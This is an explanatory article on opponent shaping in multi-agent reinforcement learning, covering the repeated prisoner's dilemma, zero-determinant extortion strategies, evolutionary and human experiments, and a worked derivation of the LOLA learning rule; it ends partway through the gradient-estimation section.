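# Opponent shaping and reciprocity: does strategic sophistication by itself make agents cooperate?

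## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and why ordinary learners defect

Opponent shaping is a family of methods for training an artificial agent alongside other learning agents. The agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the others will learn. Researchers have studied these methods mostly in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate. Ordinary learning methods tend to end in mutual defection in these games. Several shaping methods have led to cooperation, even though each agent pursued only its own reward. These results raise the question of whether self-interest will lead agents to cooperate if they become better at predicting how others learn.

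Answering this question requires separating strategic sophistication from other causes of cooperation. Strategic sophistication is how well, and how far ahead, an agent predicts and uses the adaptation of its co-player, the other agent in the game. Much of the literature calls the co-player an "opponent", even where interests overlap. In economics, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) drew a similar distinction early, in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*. They modelled a mixture of adaptive players, who respond only to their own past experience, and sophisticated players, who forecast what others will do and choose the best reply. Farsighted sophisticated players forecast several periods ahead and "teach", which means they choose the course of play that gives them the highest payoff once the others have adjusted to it.

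This kind of teaching doesn't require goodwill. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* introduces shaping with the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the Stravinsky lover never goes to the Bach concert, a friend who learns from experience is never rewarded for choosing Bach, and the Stravinsky lover always gets the preferred concert.

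Altruism and shared reward work differently because they change the agent's objective. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained pairs of agents on a grid game called Coins. Agents rewarded with the sum of both players' scores earned 68 points each per game, while agents rewarded with only their own score earned 2. But when one of these cooperators played a selfish agent, it lost 56 points and the selfish agent gained 109. The shared reward produced cooperation without any forecast of how the co-player would learn, but it gave the agents no defence against exploitation.

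Knowing more about a co-player does not guarantee cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a varied set of co-players. Agents that had to infer from the play whom they were facing came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers instead told the agents their co-player's type at the start of each game, the agents ended in mutual defection.

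### One game, many equilibria

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Most research on opponent shaping uses the payoffs that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, adopted:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1 each | player −3, co-player 0 |
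| **Player defects** | player 0, co-player −3 | −2 each |

If both players defect, each gets −2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2, so in any single round a player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round.

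Repetition changes the players' incentives because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. It also matters that nobody knows which round is the last. If the players knew, both would defect in that round. Nothing they did in the round before could then influence the last one, so they would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains this argument and the doubts about its assumptions. Researchers usually avoid the problem by using a discount factor, γ, which makes each round worth γ times as much as the one before. One can also read γ as the probability that the game continues for another round. The usual value is 0.96, which corresponds to an expected length of 25 rounds. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ gives a weighted average per round, on the same scale as the payoff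 table.

A memory-one policy looks only at the last round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely: one for the opening move and one for each of the four outcomes the last round can have had. The most famous example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player defects and never again afterwards. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after rounds in which they differed. Two constant policies fare as follows against these and some simpler co-players, in average payoff per round at γ = 0.96:

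| Co-player | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −1.00 | −1.92 |
| Grim trigger | −1.00 | −1.92 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| Coin-tosser | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| Constant cooperator | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant defector | −3.00 | −2.00 |

Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −2γ, or −1.92 at γ = 0.96. Constant cooperation averages −1, so it is better whenever γ exceeds one half. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation has the same threshold, since the player gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round. Against the coin-tosser, the player's moves don't affect the coin, so defecting gains exactly 1 every round, whatever the value of γ.

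More generally, by the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, nearly any average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure by itself (here −2) arise in some Nash equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium at −1 each, and so are two constant defectors at −2 each. Self-interested players can therefore sustain cooperation, but game theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a given pair will reach. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) name this problem of equilibrium selection as one of two basic obstacles to learning in such games. The other is that the co-player keeps changing while the agent learns.

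The equilibrium in which both players use tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect, meaning that the two policies are best replies to each other along the expected course of play but not once play leaves it. Suppose one player defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, its payoffs then alternate between 0 and −3, for a discounted average of −1.47 at γ = 0.96. Overlooking the mistake would have kept the average at −1. The prospect of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile, but a player who has to retaliate does better by not doing so. A tit-for-tat player also loses nothing by drifting into unconditional cooperation while its co-player cooperates, and unconditional cooperation gives its co-player a reason to defect.

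Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and matched each program with every other, a copy of itself and a random player. Tit-for-tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63 from people who had seen the earlier results. Axelrod concluded in *How to Promote Cooperation* that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and last if "the shadow of the future" is long enough.

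Tit-for-tat's success depended a good deal on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant that could escape cycles of retaliation won 31%. Many entrants had designed their programs to work well with tit-for-tat, and the average rate of cooperation was 75%. When the researchers reversed 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. In a field of 272 strategies, those trained by optimisation algorithms took most of the top places. None of the entrants' programs changed its own rules between matches. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity works well among reciprocators, but a learner that starts with almost no policy still has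 to learn to reciprocate.

### Why the naive learner defects

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the co-player's current policy as fixed. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the discounted reward that player 1 can expect from them. The naive learner repeats one step:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ₁ alone, and δ is the step size. A learning-aware agent would also take into account that θ₂ is about to change and that its own behaviour affects how θ₂ changes.

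In small games, a program can compute the gradient exactly. In larger games, agents estimate it by policy-gradient learning. The agent plays many games with a policy that chooses partly at random, records the discounted reward that followed each action, and makes actions that did better than expected more probable in similar situations. The agent therefore learns to account for some later consequences within a game. If the co-player retaliates three rounds after a defection, the loss counts against the defection. But the agent ignores changes in the co-player's policy between batches of games.

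So a naive learner can discover that cooperating with a reciprocator raises its own payoff, provided that it meets one. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, worked out how much reciprocity this takes. They considered co-players who respond only to the player's last move, cooperating with probability *p* after a cooperation and *q* after a defection, so *p* − *q* measures the co-player's reciprocity. One extra act of cooperation lowers the player's immediate payoff by *c* and raises the chance of getting *b* in return by *p* − *q*. In a long game without discounting, cooperating more therefore increases the player's total payoff only if *p* − *q* exceeds *c*/*b*. Here *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so the threshold is one half. A discount factor of 0.96 raises it to about 0.52.

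A co-player that cooperates with probability *p* = 0.6 after a cooperation and *q* = 0.4 after a defection reciprocates a little. But an extra cooperation lowers the player's payoff by 1 and returns only 2 × 0.96 × 0.2, or 0.38, in the next round, so the gradient points towards defection. An untrained policy is usually even less responsive, because it has not yet learned to connect its moves with the other player's. If *p* and *q* are drawn uniformly at random, *p* − *q* exceeds the break-even value of 0.52 only about one time in nine.

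Two new learners therefore tend to learn to defect against each other. Each responds too little to the other's moves to make cooperation worthwhile, so both become less likely to cooperate, whether the other has just cooperated or defected. Once both always defect, a learner that tries cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 and gets no cooperation in return, so the gradient keeps them both defecting. Mutual tit-for-tat would be better for both, but a learner that improves its strategy in small steps cannot compare distant equilibria.

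Experiments support this account. Foerster and colleagues found that independent learners mostly end in defection, and Lerer and Peysakhovich found similar results under favourable conditions. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained memory-one policies by policy gradient, started every game as though both players had just cooperated, and varied how much a lone defector could gain. Cooperation emerged reliably only when it was already the better move in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

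Ordinary learners do sometimes cooperate, which affects how much credit sophistication deserves. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value sustain cooperation. Win-stay-lose-shift is stable if the discount factor γ exceeds *c*/(*b* − *c*), and in simulations with suitable payoffs the agents learned it robustly. With the payoffs usual in research on shaping, that ratio equals 1, so no discount factor below 1 meets the condition. This is why constant defection scores slightly better than cooperation against win-stay-lose-shift (−0.98 to −1). Grim trigger only needs γ above one half, but it was fragile when agents occasionally tried random moves. The poor record of ordinary learners may therefore be partly due to payoffs that make win-stay-lose-shift, their most robust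 way to cooperate, unstable.

Wolfe and Plotkin found a different exception in a population of 2,500 gradient learners, each adjusting to all the others at once. The learners all ended up defecting when their learning rates were identical, but when the rates varied widely, the population settled near generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and, at the study's payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness collapses early in both populations, but in the varied one, slow learners that happened to start out highly reciprocal still return cooperation after the collapse, which makes cooperating worthwhile for the rest. No agent forecasts how the others will learn, so varied learning rates can produce cooperation that one might otherwise credit to foresight. The effect needs a population, however, because isolated pairs of gradient learners still end in mutual defection,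 and most experiments on shaping use pairs.

### The Coin Game and three tests

In the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced as Coins, a red and a blue player move about a small grid, five by five in the original, on which red and blue coins appear at random. A player earns 1 point for moving onto any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two players who grab every coin average zero points, since each coin gives its taker 1 point and half the time takes 2 from the other player. Leaving the other's coin alone means giving up 1 point to spare the other 2, the same proportions as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the matrix game cooperation is a single labelled move, but here it is a whole sequence of steps, and a player must infer from the other's movements whether it is cooperating. The player also needs some memory of past play, because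 the current board does not show who took whose coins.

In both games, a method can be tested against three kinds of co-player. Comparing the scores also requires knowing what information the agent had about its co-player. Foerster and colleagues, for example, tested their method both with access to the co-player's exact policy parameters and with estimates of them from observed play. Meulemans and colleagues count access to a co-player's policy or learning rule as privileged information.

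The first test matches the agent with a copy of itself. A high joint score means that agents would cooperate if everyone used the method, but it does not show that anyone would have reason to adopt it. The second test matches the agent with a naive learner to measure what it gains from the extra sophistication, and at whose expense. The agent may raise both scores, or it may extort the learner by getting it to cooperate while keeping the larger share, which a 2012 proof showed to be possible. The third test uses a more sophisticated learner that anticipates the method. If looking one step further ahead scores higher against an agent that cooperates with its copies, each side has a reason to do so, and cooperation between copies may not survive.

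## 2012: the proof that an adapting player can be extorted

By the folk theorem, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria in which one player takes most of the gains from cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can impose such a split with a simple fixed policy, which few researchers had thought possible. A memory-one policy can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs that the co-player cannot change. If the player chooses this relation well, a co-player that learns to improve its own score learns to cooperate, and most of the gains go to the player with the fixed policy.

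### How a policy ties two scores together

Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants and named the policies zero-determinant strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) gave a more elementary proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Call the players X and Y. X's probability of cooperating can change from round to round but stays between 0 and 1, so its average change per round approaches zero as the game gets longer.

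X's policy determines how large the change is after each outcome. If X has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 1/2, the change is −1/2. If X has just defected and will now cooperate with probability 7/26, the change is +7/26. These changes must add up to zero when weighted by how often each of the four outcomes occurs. Y's behaviour affects how often the outcomes occur, but it cannot change this sum. So X can make the four changes proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs, and that combination must also average zero. The only restriction is that X's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

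An extortioner chooses the combination to suit itself. Press and Dyson used the payoffs most common in the older literature: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector whose co-player gets 0. Define a player's surplus as its payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. With an extortion factor of 3, X wants its own surplus to be three times Y's, so the combination that must average zero is X's surplus minus three times Y's. One policy that achieves this is the following:

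| Last round | X's next probability of cooperating | Change in that probability | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is 26 times the change in probability. The changes average zero over a long game, so the last column does too, and X's average surplus is therefore exactly three times Y's.

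If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so X scores (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y scores 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11. If Y tosses a coin each round, X averages 2.56 and Y 1.52, and X's surplus is again three times Y's. If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating and both average 1. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with an extortion factor of 1.

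### Why an adapting co-player gives in

Y can raise its own score only by moving up the line, which raises X's score three times as fast. Y scores highest when it always cooperates, so a naive learner has an incentive to do so.

Such a learner can even escape mutual defection, where two naive learners would get stuck. If Y cooperates once after a round of mutual defection, it loses 1 point. X then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which X alone cooperates, it cooperates again with probability 1/2. Y gains 4 points each time it defects against a cooperating X, so cooperating once earns it about 2.15 points on average. Because this is more than the 1 point it loses, the gradient points towards cooperation from the start.

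Simulations by Press and Dyson suggest that small improvements always lead Y to full cooperation, though the two did not prove this. With an extortion factor of 5, they let Y climb its own payoff gradient in ten runs that differed in how easily Y could change each part of its policy. In all ten, X reached its maximum of 3.94 and Y ended with 1.59. As the factor grows, X's best score rises only towards 4.33, while Y's falls towards 1, which leaves Y almost no reason to cooperate.

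A longer memory does not help Y. Press and Dyson showed that against a memory-one policy, any policy that uses a longer history produces the same scores as some memory-one policy. Y also cannot escape by changing its policy quickly, even every round. Other zero-determinant strategies let X set Y's average score anywhere between 1 and 3 whatever Y does, although X cannot set its own score this way. All these results concern average payoffs in a very long game without discounting, and they require X to keep its policy.

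X does not have to forecast anything during the game. Press and Dyson wrote that an extortioner facing a simple learner should "go to lunch" and leave its policy running. The strategic sophistication is in choosing the policy, which they did with algebra. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an algorithm that found extortion by itself when it played naive learners.

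### Refusing the ultimatum

Press and Dyson contrasted the simple learner with a player Y that has a theory of mind, meaning that Y thinks X might change its policy in response to what Y does. Y can then refuse to cooperate, which turns the repeated prisoner's dilemma into an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the worked example, if Y always defects, it loses 0.91 points a round and X loses 2.73. Y accepts the loss in the hope that X will lower its extortion factor, perhaps to 1, which would be fair.

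Refusal works only if X is paying attention. If X has stopped watching and its strategy is fixed, Y loses its 0.91 points and gains nothing in return. If X suspects that Y has a theory of mind, it should therefore watch for signs of refusal, but doing so makes refusal worthwhile for Y. Understanding the extortion thus helps Y only if X can still change its strategy.

X also gives up some payoff by keeping its commitment. Once Y always cooperates, X could earn 5 a round by always defecting, at least until Y adapted. Hilbe and colleagues pointed out that this temptation makes successful extortion short-lived unless the extortioner is stubborn.

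The proof therefore implies that the effect of sophistication on cooperation depends on whether one player has it or both do. If only X anticipates how Y learns, Y comes to cooperate in every round and X in 7 out of 11. Both do better than under mutual defection, but X takes three quarters of the surplus, which it can do only because Y is the simpler player.

If both players adopt the same extortionate policy, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they end in mutual defection with 1 point each. Press and Dyson suggested that two players who both know the mathematics might instead negotiate, each agreeing to fix the other's score at 3. Neither would then gain by defecting, because neither could affect its own score. But this outcome requires an agreement, and knowing the strategies does not by itself produce one. Research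 from 2024 onwards found that when players keep adjusting their policies, attempts at mutual extortion can turn into cooperation.

### Extortion in evolving populations

Biologists soon asked whether extortion could spread by natural selection. As a policy spreads, it plays against copies of itself more often, so its score in self-play matters as much as its score against others. Adami and Hintze showed that extortion fails for this reason in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). Two extortioners playing each other earn only the mutual-defection payoff, while a more cooperative newcomer earns more than that against an extortioner, so a population of extortioners is not stable.

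Their simulations tested a policy that fixes the co-player's score, rather than an extortionate one. It held every co-player to 2 points, including copies of itself. Against win-stay-lose-shift it averaged 2.45 and so won every match. But win-stay-lose-shift earned 3 against its own copies and drove the score-fixing policy to extinction, whatever the initial proportions. The score-fixing players did better when they could recognise one another by a tag and cooperate among themselves, and could then displace constant defectors once they made up more than a fifth of the population. This improvement came from extra information about the co-player, and Adami and Hintze expected rivals to evolve ways around it.

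Hilbe and colleagues let populations of various sizes evolve by imitation, in a game where a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 3. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. In a group that small, a player can do well by lowering its rivals' scores, even if its own score is poor. In larger populations extortion did not last, but it helped cooperation get started. Populations that contained only constant defectors and win-stay-lose-shift players stayed mostly in defection. An extortioner and a defector score the same when they meet, so extortioners could drift into such a population, and win-stay-lose-shift players then outcompeted them. This result may not carry over to the payoffs usually used in opponent-shaping research, which make win-stay-lose-shift unstable.

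The result was different when the two players came from separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts, organisms that live inside the host and play the game with it. When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. The faster adapters lost because the hosts changed so slowly that the symbionts had to treat the hosts' policies as fixed. Adapting slowly can therefore be enough to commit a player to extortion, even if it doesn't forecast how the other side will adapt.

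Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours generous zero-determinant strategies over extortionate ones. A generous strategy ties both players' scores to the payoff for mutual cooperation, and two generous players cooperate fully. Whenever the pair falls short of that payoff, the generous player loses more than its co-player, so a generous player never outscores its co-player.

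Stewart and Plotkin proved that in a large population, no other strategy can displace a generous zero-determinant strategy by selection as long as its loss is at most twice the co-player's. They also simulated populations through ten million successful mutations, allowing any memory-one policy. Unless they were very small, these populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict, and less time than expected near extortion. The players in these models don't look ahead; generosity spreads because they copy those who score well, and in a large population most of a successful player's matches are against others like it.

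### People against extortioners

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched 60 students with computer programs for 60 rounds, without telling them how long the game would last or what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate and others generous, and each kind had a strong and a mild version. The strong extortioner used a factor of 3, as in the worked example. Against any of the programs, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

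The extortionate programs outscored their human co-players, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous programs and 34.2% with extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. A student who cooperated 10% less with the strongly extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. The students were in effect paying to punish it, and more than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

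The players may also have had too little time to learn which choices earned the most. Hilbe and colleagues doubted this, since the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 256 students and the two strong programs, varying whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only in the 500-round games in which the students knew, averaging 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26. In the last 60 rounds of those games, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. When the students did not know, generosity earned more even over 500 rounds.

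These results fit Press and Dyson's distinction, because a player has little reason to punish a program that will not change. But people may also care less about fairness when they are playing a machine, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues asked whether people would respond the same way to a human who kept to a fixed strategy.

People also extort each other under favorable conditions. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a trust game in which only the second player could gain by defecting on a cooperator. Players met a new partner every round. When first players could see how often their partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of 29 second players earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them. When first players saw only the partner's last move,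 none of 27 did. A second player who cooperates three times out of four needs first players to see that record, and to stop trusting the player if it gets worse, in order to profit from it.

Unequal power also helps extortioners. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), the 13 stronger players who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, so extortion cost the partners more than the extortioners gained.

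### Which learning rules survive selection

Most of these models apply selection to policies. Applying it to learning rules, the procedures by which players change their policies, tests more directly whether better learners come to cooperate. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) began with selfish learners, which try small random changes to a memory-one policy and keep those that raise their own payoff. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, only about 6% of 100,000 simulated pairs reached mutual cooperation.

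The alternative rule mostly keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. One learner using this rule was enough to bring most pairs to cooperation, even with a selfish partner. Starting from mutual defection, the learner begins to cooperate occasionally because that raises the total. It can then make its cooperation depend on the partner's moves, until the selfish partner does best by cooperating too.

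McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete on the payoffs they earned. Selfish learning won when rules changed about as fast as policies. When rules changed more slowly, the fairer rule invaded, and selfish learning was no longer stable in most of the classic games they studied. Neither rule predicts how the partner will learn. The cooperation came from a changed objective, which in the long run also gave learners higher payoffs for themselves.

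In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) modelled selfish learners whose sensitivity to payoffs could evolve. Each learner compares the payoff of its current action with what the other action would have earned, then decides whether to switch. A highly sensitive learner almost always moves to the better action, while an insensitive one often switches at random. In most versions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the more sensitive of two learners defected more often and earned more. Selection therefore increased sensitivity without limit, and average payoffs fell as the population learned to defect more reliably.

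In the snowdrift game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, an erratic learner could outdo a precise one. The erratic learner sometimes abandoned the arrangement that favoured its co-player, and the precise co-player then adjusted and settled into the one that favoured the erratic learner. In many snowdrift games, sensitivity therefore stopped rising at a moderate level. Couto and colleagues also sketched a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which learners choose between constant defection and tit-for-tat. There, sensitivity rose indefinitely, sensitivity settled at a finite level, or the population split into precise and erratic learners, depending on how heavily the players discounted the future.

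## 2017–2018: LOLA, the first learning rule that differentiates through the co-player's learning

Press and Dyson's extortioner fixes its policy before the game, and only its co-player learns. In 2017 Foerster and colleagues published Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a rule for an agent that learns at the same time as its co-player and tries to influence what the co-player learns. A LOLA agent predicts its co-player's next learning step, calculates how that step depends on its own policy, and adjusts its policy so that the step brings it more reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat, although each agent sought only its own reward.

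### Adding the co-player's next step to the gradient

A naive learner follows the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward if the co-player's policy stays as it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the reward it will get after the co-player has learned a little more:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

The agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner with step size η. Writing ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, the predicted step is

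Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

This step depends on θ₁, because the co-player learns from its rewards and agent 1's policy affects those rewards. Agent 1 can therefore influence how the co-player's policy changes.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The first part is agent 1's reward under the current policies. The second is the co-player's step multiplied by what agent 1 gains when the co-player moves in that direction. Differentiating the whole expression with respect to θ₁ produces three terms:

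| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ∇₁V₁ | How agent 1's reward changes with its own policy if the co-player stays put |
| η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ | How agent 1 can redirect the co-player's step, weighted by what agent 1 gains from the change |
| η (∇₂V₂)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₁ | How agent 1's policy affects its gain from the step the co-player is already taking |

LOLA uses the first two:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

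The first term in LOLA's update is the naive update, and the second is the shaping term. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), explains the shaping term with two agents, Alice and Bob. One factor measures how Alice's reward depends on Bob's policy, and the other measures how Bob's learning step depends on Alice's policy. Alice can use their product to change Bob's step to her advantage.

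OpenAI described LOLA agents as acting from "a self-interest that incorporates the goals of others". Bob's reward V₂ appears in Alice's update only because she uses it to predict his next learning step. Unlike the agents with shared rewards in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, she doesn't count his reward as part of her own.

Foerster and colleagues left out the third term to concentrate on shaping the direction of the co-player's learning, and they deferred studying its effect. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) kept the term as a key part of a more stable method. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues skipped the Taylor expansion and directly differentiated the agent's reward after the predicted step, which also restores the term. In their experience, this version gave better and more consistent results.

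The same reasoning applies to anything about the co-player that changes predictably. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proved that the gradient always splits into a direct term and a shaping term. LOLA shapes the co-player's policy parameters, while the paper's method shapes what other players believe about the agent's hidden role.

### A worked example

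Suppose that agent 1 cooperates with probability *r* if agent 2 has just cooperated and otherwise defects. Agent 2 cooperates with probability *q* in every round, regardless of what has happened. In a long game without discounting, agent 2 cooperates in a fraction *q* of rounds and agent 1 in a fraction *rq*. With the usual payoffs, each act of cooperation costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2, so the average payoffs are

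V₁ = −2 + q(2 − r)

V₂ = −2 + q(2r − 1)

The naive gradient on *r* is −*q*, because reciprocating lowers agent 1's payoff whenever agent 2 cooperates and has no benefit while agent 2's policy is fixed. Agent 2's gradient on *q* is 2*r* − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if *r* exceeds one half. If both learn naively, *r* falls below one half, *q* then falls too, and both players end with a payoff of −2.

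To find the shaping term, take the two factors separately. Agent 1's payoff rises by 2 − *r* for each unit of *q*. Agent 2's gradient rises by 2 for each unit of *r*. Multiplying these by the assumed step size gives 2η(2 − *r*), and the full LOLA gradient on *r* is

−q + 2η(2 − r)

At *q* = *r* = η = 0.5, this is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, so agent 1 becomes more reciprocal. Once *r* exceeds 0.5, agent 2 starts learning to cooperate.

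In 2010 Zhang and Lesser proposed an agent that predicts the co-player's next step and learns a best reply to it, treating the step as given. LOLA adds a calculation of how the agent's own policy changes that prediction. Without this calculation, Zhang and Lesser's agent, at the same starting point, predicts that *q* will stay at 0.5, so its gradient is −0.5 and it becomes less reciprocal. Zhao and colleagues note that this method ends in unconditional defection.

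An extension of the example shows why the result is reciprocity rather than unconditional cooperation. If agent 1 also cooperates with probability *s* after agent 2 has defected, agent 2's gradient becomes 2(*r* − *s*) − 1, so the shaping term pushes *r* up and *s* down by equal amounts. The naive gradient lowers both, so *s* always falls, while *r* rises only if the shaping term outweighs the naive gradient. If *r* rises to 1 and *s* falls to 0, agent 1 is playing tit-for-tat.

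These equations don't favour an equal division of the gains. Once agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1's payoff is −*r*, so it does best with the lowest *r* that still leads agent 2 to cooperate. Agent 2 learns to cooperate even when *r* is just above one half, where the payoffs are close to −0.5 for agent 1 and −2 for agent 2. This is the limiting case of extortion, in which agent 2 cooperates in every round for hardly more than it would get from mutual defection.

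LOLA need not reach that point. With η = 0.5 and *q* = 1, its gradient on *r* is 1 − *r*, which stays positive until *r* reaches 1, so agent 1 ends up reciprocating fully. This is partly due to a poor forecast, because the shaping term still pushes agent 1 to encourage cooperation when agent 2 already cooperates in every round. If we restore the omitted third term, which here is −η(2*r* − 1), *r* settles at 0.75.

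A smaller assumed step also makes agent 1 less generous. The table below shows where the two agents settle when η is 0.4 and their probabilities are capped at 1, compared with full reciprocity and the exploitative optimum.

| | *r* | *q* | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 uses LOLA | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| Both use LOLA | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.97 | −1.34 |
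| Full reciprocity | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exploitative optimum | just above 0.50 | 1.00 | about −0.50 | about −2.00 |

When agent 2 also uses LOLA, its gradient gains a term of −2η*q*. The more agent 2 cooperates, the more agent 1 loses by reciprocating and the more agent 1 will cut back. Agent 2 takes this into account and withholds a little cooperation, which leads agent 1 to reciprocate more. Agent 2 gains 0.16 per round from its foresight and agent 1 loses 0.22. In this example, the agents cooperate on unequal terms when only one has foresight. The terms are fairer when both have it, but the joint payoff is slightly lower. An agent that could foresee all of a naive co-player's learning would have reason to choose the exploitative optimum instead.

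### Estimating the shaping term from play

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies, a program can calculate the agents' expected discounted returns and their gradients exactly. Agent 1's return is V₁ = **p**ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹**r**₁, where **p** holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, P holds the probabilities of moving from each outcome to the next, **r**₁ holds agent 1's four payoffs, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. Larger games have no such formula, so the agents must estimate the gradients from games they have played.

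The first gradient comes from ordinary policy-gradient learning. For the second-order part, Foerster and colleagues derived the estimate

∇₁∇₂V₂ ≈ average of Σₜ γᵗ · r₂(t) · g₁(t) · g₂(t)ᵀ

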